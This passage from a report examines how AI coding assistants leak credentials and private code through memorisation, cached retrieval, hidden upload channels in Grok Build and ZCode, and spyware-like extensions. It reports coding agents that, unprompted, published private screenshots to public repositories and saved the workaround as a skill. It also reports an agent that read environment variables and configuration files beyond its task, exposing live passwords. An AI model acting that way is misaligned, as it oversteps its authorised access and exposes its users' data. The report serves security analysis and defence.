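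Huang and colleagues collected 900 GitHub files containing credentials, 50 for each of 18 types, such as keys for Amazon's cloud. They deleted the credentials and asked six tools to fill the gaps. They counted a suggestion as plausible if it had the right format, looked random and contained no ordinary words such as "EXAMPLE". They then searched GitHub for every plausible string. A model is extremely unlikely to produce an existing long random string by chance, so a match suggests memorisation.

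| Tool | Suggestions | Plausible strings | Found on GitHub |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot | 8,127 | 2,702 | 200 |
| Amazon CodeWhisperer | 736 | 129 | 18 |
| Code Llama | 194 | 100 | 24 |
| Stable Code | 70 | 52 | 11 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 551 | 445 | 8 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 Turbo) | 353 | 96 | 4 |

Copilot's totals are much higher partly because it offered up to ten suggestions per prompt. It probably invented most of the 2,502 plausible strings that the search didn't find, although some may be real keys that their owners had since removed from GitHub.

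In 103 of the 200 matches, Copilot restored the exact key that the researchers had deleted. An attacker with the same file would already have the key, unless the owner had since removed it. The other 97 matches are more worrying because Copilot produced a key from a different file.

For ethical reasons, the researchers checked only three types of credential, all test keys for payment services. Two keys worked, and both were examples from Stripe's public documentation. Five of the six tools produced one of them, which is unsurprising for a string that many programmers have copied. The study shows that assistants could repeat real credentials, but not that anyone could have used one to break into an account.

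### Measurements on newer models

In *Probing Privacy Leaks in LLM-based Code Generation via Test Generation*, Ge, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-OSS, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1. They asked each model to write a function that handles private data, such as a login check, and then to write tests for it with realistic sample values. Like the earlier researchers, they confirmed leaks by searching GitHub and reviewing the matches by hand.

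The GPT models each leaked real data in an average of 105.7 of 6,000 test cases (1.8%), and the DeepSeek models in 79.5 (1.3%). For passwords, the rates were 1.6% and 0.8%, and for secret keys 2.0% and 1.5%. The researchers again could not confirm most of the plausible keys. The GPT models produced an average of 181 each, of which the researchers could confirm only 8. They did not report whether any of the confirmed keys still worked.

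The prompts included hints about what real data looks like, and some hints contained fragments of leaks from earlier runs, so the models may have copied some of the confirmed values from the prompt rather than recalled them. Copying can't explain most of the confirmed leaks, because the models still produced about 58% of them without the hints.

Ge and colleagues also applied the CodexLeaks method and found secrets in 6.1 of every 1,000 responses, compared with 6.4 in the original study. The rate for names, addresses and similar details fell from 28 to 16 per 1,000. This suggests that newer models leaked secrets almost as often, but the 6.4 figure is based on only four cases. All five models are also older than those in today's leading assistants, for which no comparable public measurement seems to exist.

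### What filters and other remedies changed

Copilot lets users block suggestions that match public code. The filter compares a suggestion and about 150 characters of surrounding code with code on GitHub. When Huang and colleagues turned it on, the number of plausible strings fell from 2,702 to 1,396, and the number of matches fell from 200 to roughly 70. They conclude that memorised secrets decreased only by a small margin, but this understates the filter's effect, because they measured matches as a share of the plausible strings, which had also halved. CodeWhisperer's equivalent filter made almost no difference.

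Refusals help too, but an attacker can get around many of them by rewording the request. In the study by Ge and colleagues, models refused 35% of requests when the researchers included a step of writing tests and about 70% when they left it out, which also reduced confirmed leaks by about three quarters.

A more direct check would scan every suggestion for strings that look like credentials and remove them. Huang and colleagues propose this and note that the overhead adds up over many requests. The check wouldn't need to distinguish real keys from invented ones, since a programmer has no use for an invented key either.

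Leaked private code is harder to detect than a leaked key, which must be reproduced exactly to be useful. *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (2026) found that a model can write code that does the same thing as its training code but is worded differently. In one example, the model's version behaved exactly like the original in tests but scored only 0.40 out of 1 on a common measure of textual overlap. A filter that looks for matching text could therefore miss a company's unpublished algorithm.

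Developers can also act before or during training. Removing duplicates from the training data should help with strings that appear many times, and removing credentials helps even when a credential appears only once. Outside researchers can't measure the effect of either step on commercial models, because they can't retrain them. Differential privacy, which mathematically limits how much any single training record can influence the model, doesn't require anyone to recognise secrets first.

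The sure way to remove a secret from a trained model is to clean the data and retrain, which is expensive. Machine unlearning is meant to make the model forget particular text without retraining from scratch. *Scrub It Out!* (2025) counts a passage as forgotten when the model reproduces it no better than code it wasn't trained on. The model's developer still has to know which passages to remove, and a company whose code was included by accident may not know to request removal.

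### Lasso's finding about old copies

In August 2024, the security company Lasso saw a LinkedIn post claiming that OpenAI had trained on private GitHub repositories and was exposing their contents. Lasso's *Wayback Copilot* (2025) reports that the repository in question had once been public and that Microsoft's search engine Bing still listed its pages. ChatGPT searched the web through Bing, so it could confirm that the repository existed, but it made up the contents from the repository's name.

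Lasso then discovered that one of its own private repositories had briefly been public by mistake. When its researchers asked Microsoft Copilot, a general chat assistant separate from GitHub Copilot, about the repository, it returned the real contents. Bing had saved a copy while the repository was public, and Copilot could still read that copy after Lasso made the repository private.

This is retrieval rather than memorisation, because the assistant fetched a stored document and put it into the model's context, so the model didn't need to have learned the text in training. Retrieval can return a whole file accurately, even if the file was online only once and briefly. It is also easier to stop, because deleting the stored copy removes the source, whereas a memorised string remains in the model.

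To estimate the scale, Lasso listed repositories that organisations had made public at some point in 2024, checked which were no longer accessible, and looked for those in Bing's cache. It extracted data from 20,580 repositories belonging to 16,290 organisations, including Google, IBM and Microsoft. These contained more than 300 tokens, keys and other secrets. Lasso also found over 100 internal software packages whose names an attacker could register publicly, in the hope that company computers would install the attacker's version. Lasso got these totals by searching the cache directly, and some of the repositories may have been deleted rather than made private.

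This was a real-world exposure, though Lasso doesn't report any thefts. Some of the credentials allowed access to companies' systems, according to Lasso's press release of February 26 (Lasso, 2025). Lasso notified Microsoft in November 2024 and alerted the affected organisations. Microsoft rated the issue as low severity and called the caching acceptable, but it blocked public access to the cached pages. The press release dates the block to January 2025, while the technical report says it took two weeks.

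The block applied to people but not to Copilot. On January 14, 2025, after the change, Lasso used Copilot to retrieve code from another repository that was no longer on GitHub. Neither of Lasso's accounts reports a complete fix.

### Which code vendors may train on

A model can memorise private code only if that code is in its training data. Niu and colleagues warned in 2023 that Copilot's models learned from users' private code, citing GitHub's policy on telemetry. GitHub says it trained its first models on publicly available data and hand-written samples, and later added data from Microsoft employees' use of Copilot. Since April 24, 2026, it has also trained on data from customers with individual plans, unless they opt out.

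The three vendors below make the same basic distinction between individual and business customers:

| Vendor | Individual plans | Business plans |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot | Free, Pro and Pro+: trains on usage data unless the user opts out | Business and Enterprise: no training |
| Anthropic, including Claude Code | Free, Pro and Max: trains if the user's setting allows it | Team, Enterprise and API: no training unless the customer opts in |
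| OpenAI | ChatGPT for individuals: trains unless the user opts out | Business, Enterprise, Edu and API: no training unless the customer opts in |

The terms for Claude Code come from Anthropic's *Data usage*, and those for individual ChatGPT users come from OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*. ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to companies' terms, found OpenAI's rule for business customers unchanged in July.

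GitHub says it doesn't train on private repositories "at rest", meaning the copies stored on its servers. But if Ana has an individual plan and Copilot reads her planning note while helping her, the note becomes usage data, which GitHub may train on unless she has opted out, even if the repository is private. GitHub may share this data with Microsoft but not with independent model providers. GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026) says the company removes identifying details when possible, but this doesn't guarantee that it removes every secret.

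Anthropic keeps data for five years if an individual user allows training and for 30 days otherwise. Anthropic says it filters or obscures sensitive data and won't use deleted conversations for future training. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, conversations flagged for a safety review may help train the models its safety team uses, even if the user doesn't allow training.

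A company with a business plan can still lose this protection if an employee uses a personal account for work. GitHub excludes usage data from training if it comes from repositories owned by its enterprise customers, but this exclusion may not cover copies that employees keep elsewhere. Washington State University's *GitHub Copilot Interaction Data Usage Policy* bans the use of personal Copilot plans for the university's code unless the user has turned training off and obtained written approval.

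### Whether an attacker could target one company

Relying on a model's memorisation is a poor way to steal a particular company's code. The code would have to enter the training data, pass any filters and be memorised well enough for the model to reproduce it. The attacker would then need a prompt that resembles the text around the original code, which is difficult to write for code they have never seen. A former employee might manage this, but may also know easier ways to get the code.

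The attacker would also have trouble recognising a real secret. The researchers confirmed their matches by searching public code, but a secret that was always private won't be there. The attacker would have to try each plausible key on the service it belongs to, where failed logins may attract attention. The model would have invented many of the keys, and others would have expired in the months between the collection of the training data and the model's release. By contrast, prompt injection against an employee's agent could obtain keys that are currently in use.

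The method suits someone who wants any working key, no matter whose it is. Even then, searching public repositories directly is often simpler. However, when Niu and colleagues entered the text of their 43 successful prompts into GitHub's search, they found leaks for only 9. A model might also retain a key that its owner has since deleted from GitHub. The studies exclude such cases because the search used to confirm leaks can't find deleted keys.

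Retrieval is a more practical way to target a particular company, because an attacker can ask for a repository by name and get its exact text. It works only if the repository was once public and a copy survives. Making the repository private again doesn't delete existing copies, so a company that has exposed a repository, even for an hour, should replace every credential in it.

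## Code collected by the assistant's own software

A vendor's training terms cover code that the vendor has already received. How much it receives depends on the assistant's software, which runs on the developer's computer and can read the whole project without a request from the model. In 2026, developers found that two coding agents, Grok Build and ZCode, were packaging entire repositories for upload. A security firm also found two assistant extensions that secretly uploaded their users' files.

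### What a remote assistant has to send

If Ana asks her agent why her calendar shows the wrong date, and it opens three files to find out, only those three files have to reach the server that runs the model. But in a large project, the agent first has to find the right files, so some assistants build a searchable index in advance. To build the index, the software has to process every file, including many that no task will ever need.

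Cursor's security page, as it stood in 2025, described how the assistant's index works. The program on the developer's computer calculates a hash of every file, a short fingerprint that changes whenever the content does. It combines the file hashes in each folder into a folder hash, and repeats this up the folder tree until it has a single hash for the project. If the project hash matches the one on Cursor's server, nothing has changed. Otherwise, the program compares the hashes at each level to find the changed files and uploads only those.

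Cursor splits each file into pieces, such as single functions, and turns each piece into an embedding, a long list of numbers calculated so that pieces with similar meanings get similar numbers. The server stores the embedding with the piece's line numbers and a masked file path. Cursor masks the path by encrypting each folder and file name separately with a key that stays on the developer's computer, so the stored path shows how the folders are nested but not what they are called.

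When Ana asks about dates, the server turns her question into an embedding as well, finds the stored embeddings closest to it, and returns their masked paths and line numbers. The program on her computer unmasks the paths, reads those lines from her disk and sends them to the model. Cursor can therefore search her code without keeping a copy of it.

Accounts differ on whether the code leaves her computer during indexing. Gergely writes in *Grok's CLI caught uploading all your local files to the cloud* that Cursor creates the embeddings locally and sends only those. Cursor wrote on its own page that the program uploads the code in small pieces, and that the server calculates the embeddings and discards the text when the request ends. If that is still true, all the code in an indexed project leaves her computer, except for files she has excluded, and its protection depends on the server discarding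 the text.

Embeddings can also reveal much of the text they were made from. In *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023) recovered 92% of 32-token passages exactly, using the embeddings and access to the model that had produced them. Their program generates a candidate text, calculates its embedding, and revises the text until its embedding matches the target. Most functions are longer than 32 tokens, which makes exact recovery harder, but partial recovery could still show a thief what a company is building. Cursor acknowledged that someone who broke into its database could learn things about the indexed code.

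### What Grok Build sent

xAI, the maker of Grok Build, is Elon Musk's AI company, which now belongs to SpaceX and also goes by SpaceXAI. In July 2026, an independent researcher published *What xAI's Grok Build CLI Actually Sends to xAI* (cereblab, 2026), an analysis of version 0.2.93. The researcher put unique marker strings in the files of test repositories and a fake API key and password in a settings file, then ran Grok Build's traffic through a program that decrypted and recorded it. Any marker in the recording showed which file had left the machine.

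The recordings showed Grok Build sending data through separate channels to the model and to a storage service on Google's cloud. When it read the settings file, it sent the fake key and password to the model unchanged, as one would expect from any agent with a remote model. It also put them in an archive of the session and sent that to storage, so a real password could have stayed on xAI's servers after the model had answered.

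The storage channel also carried files the model had never seen. In the largest test, cereblab ran Grok Build on a repository with about 12 GB of random data. The program sent 196,705 bytes to the model and 5,476,083,317 bytes to storage, in 73 chunks of about 75 MB:

5,476,083,317 ÷ 196,705 ≈ 27,800

Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026) gives a ratio of about 26,000, probably because it divided rounded figures. The ratio proves that the model didn't receive the files, since 5 GB of random data can't fit into the 192 KB the model received. The Next Web's *Grok Build was uploading entire Git repositories to xAI's cloud* describes the upload as 27,800 times what the coding task required, but the size of the test repository determined that number, so it is a poor guide to what happened on ordinary projects. One of cereblab's real projects produced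 an upload of only 152,102 bytes.

That smaller upload is the stronger evidence. The researcher planted a marked file in the project and told Grok Build to reply "OK" without opening any files. The program still uploaded the project as a Git bundle, a single file that holds a repository's committed files and their history. From the captured bundle, cereblab restored 47 files, including the planted one with its marker. A second, unrelated project gave the same result. In a similar test, the marker from an unread file didn't appear in the model channel. The model had therefore apparently followed the instruction, while the software around it sent the file to storage.

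The commit history makes such an upload more dangerous. If Ana once committed her mail password and deleted it a day later, her current files no longer contain the password, but the bundle still does.

Grok Build uploaded the repository even with its "Improve the model" setting off, though many users would have expected turning it off to prevent the upload. The response from xAI's server still listed uploads as enabled. The uploads also didn't depend on the model responding. During the 12 GB test, the model stopped responding after cereblab reached the free usage limit, but the server accepted another 76 storage requests.

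At first, cereblab measured only the traffic of Grok Build's main process and wrongly concluded, in an early draft of the analysis, that the large uploads had failed. A separate process was doing the uploading. A company that monitors only an assistant's main process could make the same mistake.

### What the analysis left open

According to cereblab, the tests prove that code left the machine and that xAI's server accepted and stored it, but not that xAI trained on it. The researcher stopped the 12 GB test before the upload finished, and kept no logs of three tests with smaller repositories. The search for a public description of the uploads covered only the installation and quick-start material, so xAI may have described them elsewhere. The fake credentials didn't have the format of real keys, so Grok Build might have masked real ones.

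It was also unclear whether Grok Build uploaded files that Git ignores, which often hold secrets. The Hacker News reports that such a file stayed out of the bundle unless someone had ever committed it, which follows from how bundles work. But Grok Build seems to have used other kinds of archive. Willison (2026), in *xai-org/grok-build, now open source*, quotes a user who ran Grok Build in their home folder and reported that it uploaded their server login keys, password database and photos. This is one person's account, but a user called wetlink, commenting on cereblab's analysis, describes a local log with 339 repository archives queued for upload. One session in that log covered a whole home folder.

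The researcher also couldn't rule out that some setting would stop the uploads, and wetlink found one. An entry in a local configuration file blocked the repository uploads even when other settings were meant to force them. This partly supports xAI's statement, quoted in Slashdot's *'Grok Build' Coding Tool Open Sourced This Week*, that users had always been able to disable uploads. But the entry would have been little use to someone who had switched off "Improve the model" and had no reason to look for a second setting.

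In a comparison by cereblab, summarised by The Hacker News, Claude Code and Codex sent no repository bundle, unlike Grok Build. Gemini sent none while idle, but its test on a realistic task ended early because of a usage limit. These tests cannot establish Gergely's broader claim that the major competitors have never violated their users' trust in this way.

### xAI's response

On July 13, cereblab ran the same version six more times and saw no uploads to storage. The server was now sending a setting that disabled them, and another developer saw the same setting on his account. A server setting can stop or restart uploads quickly because nobody has to install an update. According to The Hacker News, version 0.2.99 still contained the upload code.

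Musk promised xAI would delete all user data uploaded until then. The company said it had never stored code from teams with zero data retention, an arrangement under which a vendor keeps no copy of what it processes. It told other users about a privacy command that turns off retention and deletes earlier data. The Next Web noted that no independent audit had confirmed the deletion. Axios reported that it was also unclear how many users the uploads affected, how long xAI had kept the data and whether anyone had looked at it.

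Deletion also can't undo an exposure. The Hacker News advised users to replace every credential that Grok Build had read or that had ever been in a committed file.

xAI didn't explain why the software collected whole repositories. Musk wrote that keeping some data helps with debugging, and Gergely objects that Git history and secrets are no use for that. The objection seems slightly too strong. Wetlink's log lists archives from before and after each turn, and comparing the two could show an engineer how an edit went wrong. But the same pairs would also suit training, and debugging rarely requires a project's entire past.

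On July 15, xAI published Grok Build's source code. Willison counted 844,530 lines and found remnants of the upload code, including a function that now only returns an error. xAI released the code as a single commit, so its history doesn't show who added the uploads or when. xAI also said it had turned off retention by default for all users from July 12.

The company's documentation has since become clearer. Tech Dev Notes' *xAI Docs* (2026) records that on July 28 xAI added a section on Grok Build's privacy controls. The version updated on October 10, SpaceXSI's *Security*, says that users see a screen asking whether the company may retain data to improve its product and model, and that they can change their answer later. This improves consent, but the section covers only what the company keeps, not what Grok Build sends.

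### ZCode's encrypted archives

Two months later, a similar problem came to light at Z.ai, a Beijing company formerly called Zhipu. Its desktop coding agent, ZCode, had more than a million users by mid-August and twice as many a month later, according to a broker's report cited in *智谱ZCode“偷传代码”风波* (古月, 2026), an article on the Chinese financial site Caijing.

*Inside ZCode* (ferstar, 2026), a developer's report of September 18, describes a 313 MB encrypted file he found in ZCode's folder while trying to free up disk space. The file's status record showed that it contained one of his commercial projects and that ZCode had tried and failed to upload it 564 times. He took the program apart and found that the file was meant to go to a storage service run by Alibaba, whose servers ZCode contacted directly after getting permission from Z.ai.

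ZCode had encrypted the archive with a fresh key and then locked that key with a second one that Z.ai's server supplied. Only a matching private key on Z.ai's side could unlock it, so neither ferstar nor the ZCode program on his computer could open the file. But the program had also saved an unencrypted list of the contents, which Tokenstead's *ZCode uploads your git history; Z.ai holds the only key* reproduces. It covered 42,411 files:

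| Content | Size | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Git's cache of large files, such as images | 196.1 MB | 56.8% |
| Git's stored versions of the project's files | 102.2 MB | 29.6% |
| Git's log of local changes | 0.6 MB | 0.2% |
| Current source code and documents | 46.2 MB | 13.4% |

Git's own data therefore made up 86.6% of the archive, and the files ferstar was actually working on less than a seventh.

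ferstar argues that a key only the server can use has one purpose, to let the server read the code whenever it wants. There is a more ordinary explanation for part of this. Locking data with the recipient's key is a standard way to protect it on the way there, and a service that analyses code in the cloud has to be able to read it. The design makes less sense for restoring earlier versions on the user's own computer, which was also among the feature's stated purposes. For that, a local copy that the program can open would be enough.

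According to Tokenstead's summary of ferstar's findings, ZCode packed the project and tried to upload it whenever a user was logged in, even with the two settings that seemed relevant turned off. "Optimize Experience" controlled only whether Z.ai could use the data for training, and "Repo Snapshot Indexing" controlled only whether the server indexed a snapshot after receiving it. The logs of one session showed 62 snapshots. ferstar's remedy was to lock the folder so that ZCode couldn't write archives to it.

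### Which uploads went through

Because ferstar's archive never left his computer, it proves only an attempted upload. Other evidence shows that Z.ai did receive some snapshots. The table combines reports from two articles by Stan, *Z.ai ZCode is open source now, minus its commit history* (2026) and the earlier *Only Z.ai can open the code Z.ai uploaded* (2026), and from Novaknown's *ZCode Could Send Your Git History to Z.AI* (2026).

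| Reported by | Material | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ferstar | Commercial project, 313 MB | 564 failed attempts |
| ferstar | Public repository with 538 files, about 15 KB compressed | Accepted |
| The blogger Feng Ruohang | At least three files | Uploaded, according to him |
| A user on Z.ai's public feedback page | Snapshots with full Git history, indexing setting off | Accepted by Alibaba's storage, according to the user |
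| The maintainer of ZCode WebUI, a community project | Snapshots from 12 workspaces | 10 uploads confirmed by the server; two encrypted files (177 MiB in total) unconfirmed |

古月 says ferstar's large archive failed to upload because of its size. That fits the design, since the server sets a maximum upload size, and the two unconfirmed files in the last row were also large. If so, the limit kept some big commercial projects from being uploaded, and small ones were more exposed. The reports come from a few technically skilled users, so they don't establish how many of ZCode's customers had code uploaded this way.

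### Z.ai's explanation and changes

Z.ai apologised on the day ferstar published. According to 凤凰网科技's *智谱ZCode就代码库数据上传致歉* (2026), the company traced the problem to code repository indexing, a feature that supported both the restoring of earlier versions and Repo Wiki, which writes pages explaining a project. Creating such a page could trigger an upload. Z.ai said it destroyed the data as soon as the page was finished, and that the feature had affected some users because it was on by default.

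This doesn't fully match what users reported. They saw snapshots before ordinary prompts and after finished tasks, and at least one saw uploads accepted while indexing was switched off. According to 古月, users also found that uploads continued after the apology.

Z.ai then removed Repo Wiki and the upload process in version 3.14.0 and published source code for ZCode on September 21. TechNode's *Zhipu says ZCode removed repository-upload paths after data controversy* (2026) describes this as a security overhaul. Stan accepted ferstar's confirmation that the upload code was gone, but the published repository contained only two commits, so outsiders can't trace how the feature developed. According to 古月, developers also noticed that Z.ai still offers a closed-source version. The published code can't prove what that version does.

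Z.ai said that it had kept none of the code and never trained on it. It had two organisations examine the result, and *智谱 ZCode 官宣开源* (杨, 2026) reports their findings. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology found no data in the storage area, and the security firm NSFOCUS found that Z.ai had deleted the storage area itself. Both confirmed that version 3.14.0 no longer creates or uploads snapshots. These checks go further than xAI's unaudited promise, but inspecting the storage area after the cleanup can't show whether anyone had already read or copied the files.

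### MaliciousCorgi

In January 2026, the security firm Koi reported on two VS Code extensions that hid their collection much more thoroughly, in a campaign it called MaliciousCorgi. The extensions, ChatGPT - 中文版 and ChatMoss, had 1.5 million installs between them. Both worked as AI assistants, answering questions, explaining errors and completing code. For completions, they sent about 20 lines around the cursor to a server, as a legitimate assistant might.

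Koi found three more ways the extension collected data in the background. When a user opened a file, the extension captured the whole file, even if the user never asked about it, and captured it again after each edit. The server could also make the extension collect up to 50 files from the project at any time, of any type except images. Finally, an invisible element in the extension's window loaded four commercial analytics services, which can identify a device and track what its user does.

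According to Koi, the files went to servers in China without the users' knowledge. The firm suspects the tracking was used to pick out the most valuable targets, but it offers no direct evidence. It also writes as if all 1.5 million developers had their workspaces taken, but that figure counts installs rather than people, and Koi doesn't say how often the server triggered a collection. Both extensions were still in the official marketplace when Koi, which sells software for vetting extensions, published its findings.

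### Purpose, disclosure and consent

All three products were working assistants with a second channel that collected files the user's request didn't require. Users couldn't have noticed the collection from the answers on the screen. To tell a spying extension from a careless vendor, one has to look at why the company collected the files and what it told its users.

The purpose of ZCode's uploads is the easiest to identify, because its visible Repo Wiki feature had to process code somewhere. That feature explains an upload after the user asks for a wiki page, but not a snapshot of the complete history before every prompt. Debugging is a possible purpose for Grok Build's uploads, though xAI never explained it in detail. No ordinary function of an assistant seems to need a server that can retrieve 50 files on command, so Koi's description of the extensions as spyware is convincing even if we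 don't know who wanted the files.

Neither vendor clearly told users what its software collected. According to The Next Web, xAI had advertised that nothing from a user's codebase would reach its servers during a session, which can't be true of any agent that relies on a remote model. Novaknown reports that Z.ai's privacy policy covered text, files and code that users submit in conversations, but didn't explicitly mention packaged repository histories. Novaknown also quotes a statement in ZCode's documentation that Git's folders never reach the wiki's model. That statement could be accurate but still mislead users, because the software could upload the folders without showing them to the model.

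Accepting a general privacy policy is weak consent to collection this extensive. Users who agree that a company may use their data to improve its products probably think of their questions and the answers, not of passwords they deleted from a project years ago. Both vendors also turned the collection on by default, so users had to learn of it before they could object. A vendor can disclose what it collects even when its system processes a whole project. Cursor's documentation for its index said what the server receives, what it keeps and what a thief might learn from it.

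### Three different controls

Much of the confusion over Grok Build and ZCode came from settings that sounded broader than they were. A training opt-out limits what a vendor may do with code it has, and a retention setting limits how long the vendor keeps it. With either setting, code can still leave the computer unless its transmission is blocked.

| Control | Grok Build 0.2.93 | ZCode before version 3.14.0 |
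|---|---|---|
| Training opt-out | "Improve the model"; uploads continued when it was off | "Optimize Experience"; uploads continued when it was off |
| Retention setting | Privacy command; cereblab found that it didn't limit what the program sent | None reported; Z.ai says it destroyed uploads after use |
| Block on transmission | An entry in a configuration file, and from July 13 a switch on xAI's server | None in the program's settings, according to ferstar |

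Suppose Ana's agent uploads her whole project and she has opted out of training. Her planning note won't influence a future model if the vendor keeps its word, but it may sit on the vendor's servers, where an intruder or a dishonest employee could find it. If she also turns off retention, the vendor should delete the note after using it. The note has still left her computer, though, and the vendor might be wrong about having deleted every copy.

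Promises not to retain data also often have exceptions. OpenAI's *Our commitment to zero data retention* says that the company keeps images flagged as possible child abuse material, even from customers with zero retention. Axios reports that Anthropic keeps data from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for 30 days for safety work, despite zero-retention agreements with several business customers. These exceptions apply to code that other companies pass on to these vendors. *AI Privacy*, from the documentation of Zed, another code editor, promises that model providers won't train on users' code. It also promises that they won't retain the code, except for certain models whose providers require retention. After the ZCode affair, Z.ai announced that its model platform would stop storing requests and answers, but it exempted several functions, as well as data it must keep by law.

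These controls also differ in who can check them. Users can record what leaves their own computer, as cereblab did, or have someone with the skills do it for them. Encryption makes this check harder, because a recording of ZCode's traffic would have shown an upload's size and destination but not its contents. Users can't inspect a vendor's storage or training data, so they have to rely on the vendor or an auditor for those. The results of a check can also go out of date. Grok Build's behaviour changed overnight without an update, though that change happened to favour the user.

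A developer can block a separate storage channel without losing any help from the model, but has to leave the model channel open because a remote model can't work on code it never receives. If the agent reads a settings file that contains a password, the password still goes to the vendor, and then only the vendor's training and retention terms protect it.

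## Leaks that no attacker caused

Grok Build and ZCode sent code to the companies that made them. An assistant can also make private material public, even if nobody attacks it and its maker never wanted the data. It may publish the material because its task seems to require that, or save a secret in a file that the developer later shares.

### Screenshots for reviewers

When programmers change how a program looks, reviewers often want before-and-after screenshots. A person can add an image to a pull request on GitHub's website, and GitHub will host it. Agents usually work through GitHub's command-line program, which could add text to a pull request but not images.

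*PixelLeak*, a report by the security firm Glow (September 29, 2026), describes how agents got around this. They put the screenshots in a public repository and referred to them from the private pull request. The reviewers could see the images, but so could anyone else who found the repository.

Glow found more than 13,000 internal images in over 900 repositories, posted by developers at 343 organisations (*AI agents leak 13K screenshots from 343 tech firms*, Corvin, 2026). At a manufacturer with over 100,000 employees, a developer asked an agent to verify a fix to an internal billing screen, and the agent's screenshots contained a utility company's billing records. A financial services firm exposed its treasury console and a withdrawal screen for a named client.

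These were incidents because the data was real. Heaton (2026) writes in *Nobody attacked. The AI agent published the screenshots itself* that nothing was stolen, but every visitor could open the images, so it is hard to see how anyone could know that.

In 93% of cases, the repository belonged to an employee's personal account, so a company that checked only its official GitHub organisation would have missed it. Most tools that search for leaked secrets scan only text, so they also miss passwords and customer records in images. The manufacturer's images were still online when Glow contacted it.

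### How an agent arrives at a public repository

Glow reproduced the behaviour in its laboratory with Claude Code running Opus 5. The agent's task was to change the colour of a header in a Minesweeper game stored in a private repository, and to show the result. According to its recorded reasoning, GitHub's image proxy fetches images without logging in, so screenshots stored in the private repository would appear broken in the pull request. The agent was also trying to keep every file except the game's single web page out of that repository. It concluded that it had to host the screenshots elsewhere and wrote, "so I created a new public repo".

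The agent solved the problem without considering who else could see the solution. Without the second condition, it could have stored the screenshots in the private repository and posted ordinary links for reviewers to open. It could also have told the user that it had no private way to attach images. Glow says this reasoning is representative of cases at many of the affected organisations. The test shows that a strong model can make this mistake without any planted text, but it doesn't measure how often that happens.

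Agents may not have caused all the leaks in Glow's count. At about a third of the organisations, developers used gitshot, a small open-source tool that publishes screenshots for code reviews. Glow says that agents found and used it on their own at "several large organizations". At the others, a person may have chosen it, and the agent would only have followed the team's usual practice.

### A workaround saved as a skill

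The largest leak Glow describes happened at a software vendor. Agents working for several of its engineers began posting screenshots publicly in early July. Within a week, more than a dozen agents had saved the method as a skill to use on every development ticket. They uploaded over a thousand screenshots and recordings, with descriptions of features weeks or months from release.

Once the method was saved as a skill, agents no longer had to work out whether a public repository was acceptable. A person who reviewed the skill could have stopped all the later uploads at once, but nobody had an obvious reason to review it because each pull request looked normal.

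Pipeline Mag's *PixelLeak* (2026), an AI-generated article, reports that GitHub's command-line program can now attach images. If so, agents can do this privately, but a saved skill may still direct agents to the public repository until someone rewrites it.

Glow also wants companies to stop agents from working unattended, according to *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos* (Markovic, 2026). Asking the user to confirm before the agent creates a public repository would be useful because that step is rare and clearly risky.

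People also publish private material themselves when they use AI tools. Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026) reports that the security firm Red Access found 380,000 publicly accessible items built with tools such as Lovable and Replit. About 5,000 of them, or 1.3%, contained sensitive corporate data. Many users of these tools have no training in programming or security and may not realise that an internal tool they build is open to everyone.

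### The NordLayer case

An agent can expose secrets by reading too much, even if it publishes nothing. *'I leaked secrets'* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports a case involving NordLayer, which sells network security to businesses. During a routine code review, a coding agent couldn't find its configuration file, then collected all the variables set on the computer, which often include credentials, and exposed live passwords. Across ten sessions, it repeatedly read entire configuration files, and the exposed material included production passwords and tokens for a personnel system.

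"Leaked" may mean only that the passwords entered the agent's context, and so reached the model's provider if the model was remote. It is unclear whether anyone else received them, so the case is weaker evidence of a public leak than PixelLeak. The agent's statement that it leaked secrets is also weak evidence, because a model can describe its own actions incorrectly. A recording of the data that left the computer, like the one cereblab made of Grok Build, would be better evidence.

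The repetition is easier to explain. Udinmwen writes that agents lack institutional memory and ignore past warnings. A user's correction in one session doesn't carry over to the next unless someone saves it, for example in an instruction file. Agents at the software vendor in Glow's study did save a lesson, but it was the wrong one.

### Commands saved with their passwords

When a user answers a Claude Code approval prompt with "Yes, and don't ask again", Claude Code saves a rule in a settings file inside the project folder. TechSpot's *Claude Code's "don't ask again" button is leaking passwords and API keys* (2026) explains that the rule is sometimes a general pattern but often the full text of the command.

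Suppose Ana asks her agent to look something up in her calendar program's database. The agent proposes a command that includes the password the database requires. Ana approves the command permanently, which saves it in the settings file with the password in plain text. The password stays there after the task is finished.

Saving the exact command has a security advantage, because Ana's approval then covers only that command. Cornelißen (2026), in *Claude Code speichert Passwörter in Freigaben*, recommends approving patterns instead, which keeps specific arguments out of the file. But a pattern also permits commands that Ana has never seen, and an attacker who steers her agent could run them. She can avoid both problems by keeping the password out of the command.

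Cornelißen reports that the software security company Apiiro examined 16 coding agents and found that only Claude Code writes the full command to a project file by default. Apiiro got the same result with the recent models Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1. A better model wouldn't fix this, because the program around the model saves the rule.

### How the settings file becomes public

Anthropic intended this file to stay on one computer. When Claude Code creates it in a Git repository, it adds the file to the list of files that Git ignores on that computer. The list doesn't travel with the project. Cornelißen names three situations in which the protection fails:

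- The folder becomes a Git repository only after Claude Code has created the file.
- Someone downloads the project to another computer, where the entry is missing.
- Someone has already committed the file. Git then keeps tracking it, and each new rule can end up in the next commit.

People who know security well can also leak secrets this way. A post on ironPeak describes how its author, who works in security, found database passwords and API keys in a settings file he had committed. He had been approving commands after looking at them for "half a second".

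The file can also become public through a software package. When the npm program builds a package from the project folder, it includes Claude Code's folder by default, without a warning. According to TechTalks' *The silent threat of Claude Code (and other AI coding assistants)*, the tools for publishing Python, Ruby and Java packages can have the same problem.

After a file leaks, its owner has to replace every credential it ever contained, because a deleted file remains in Git's history and a published npm package may survive in caches even after its author withdraws it.

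### Counting the exposed secrets

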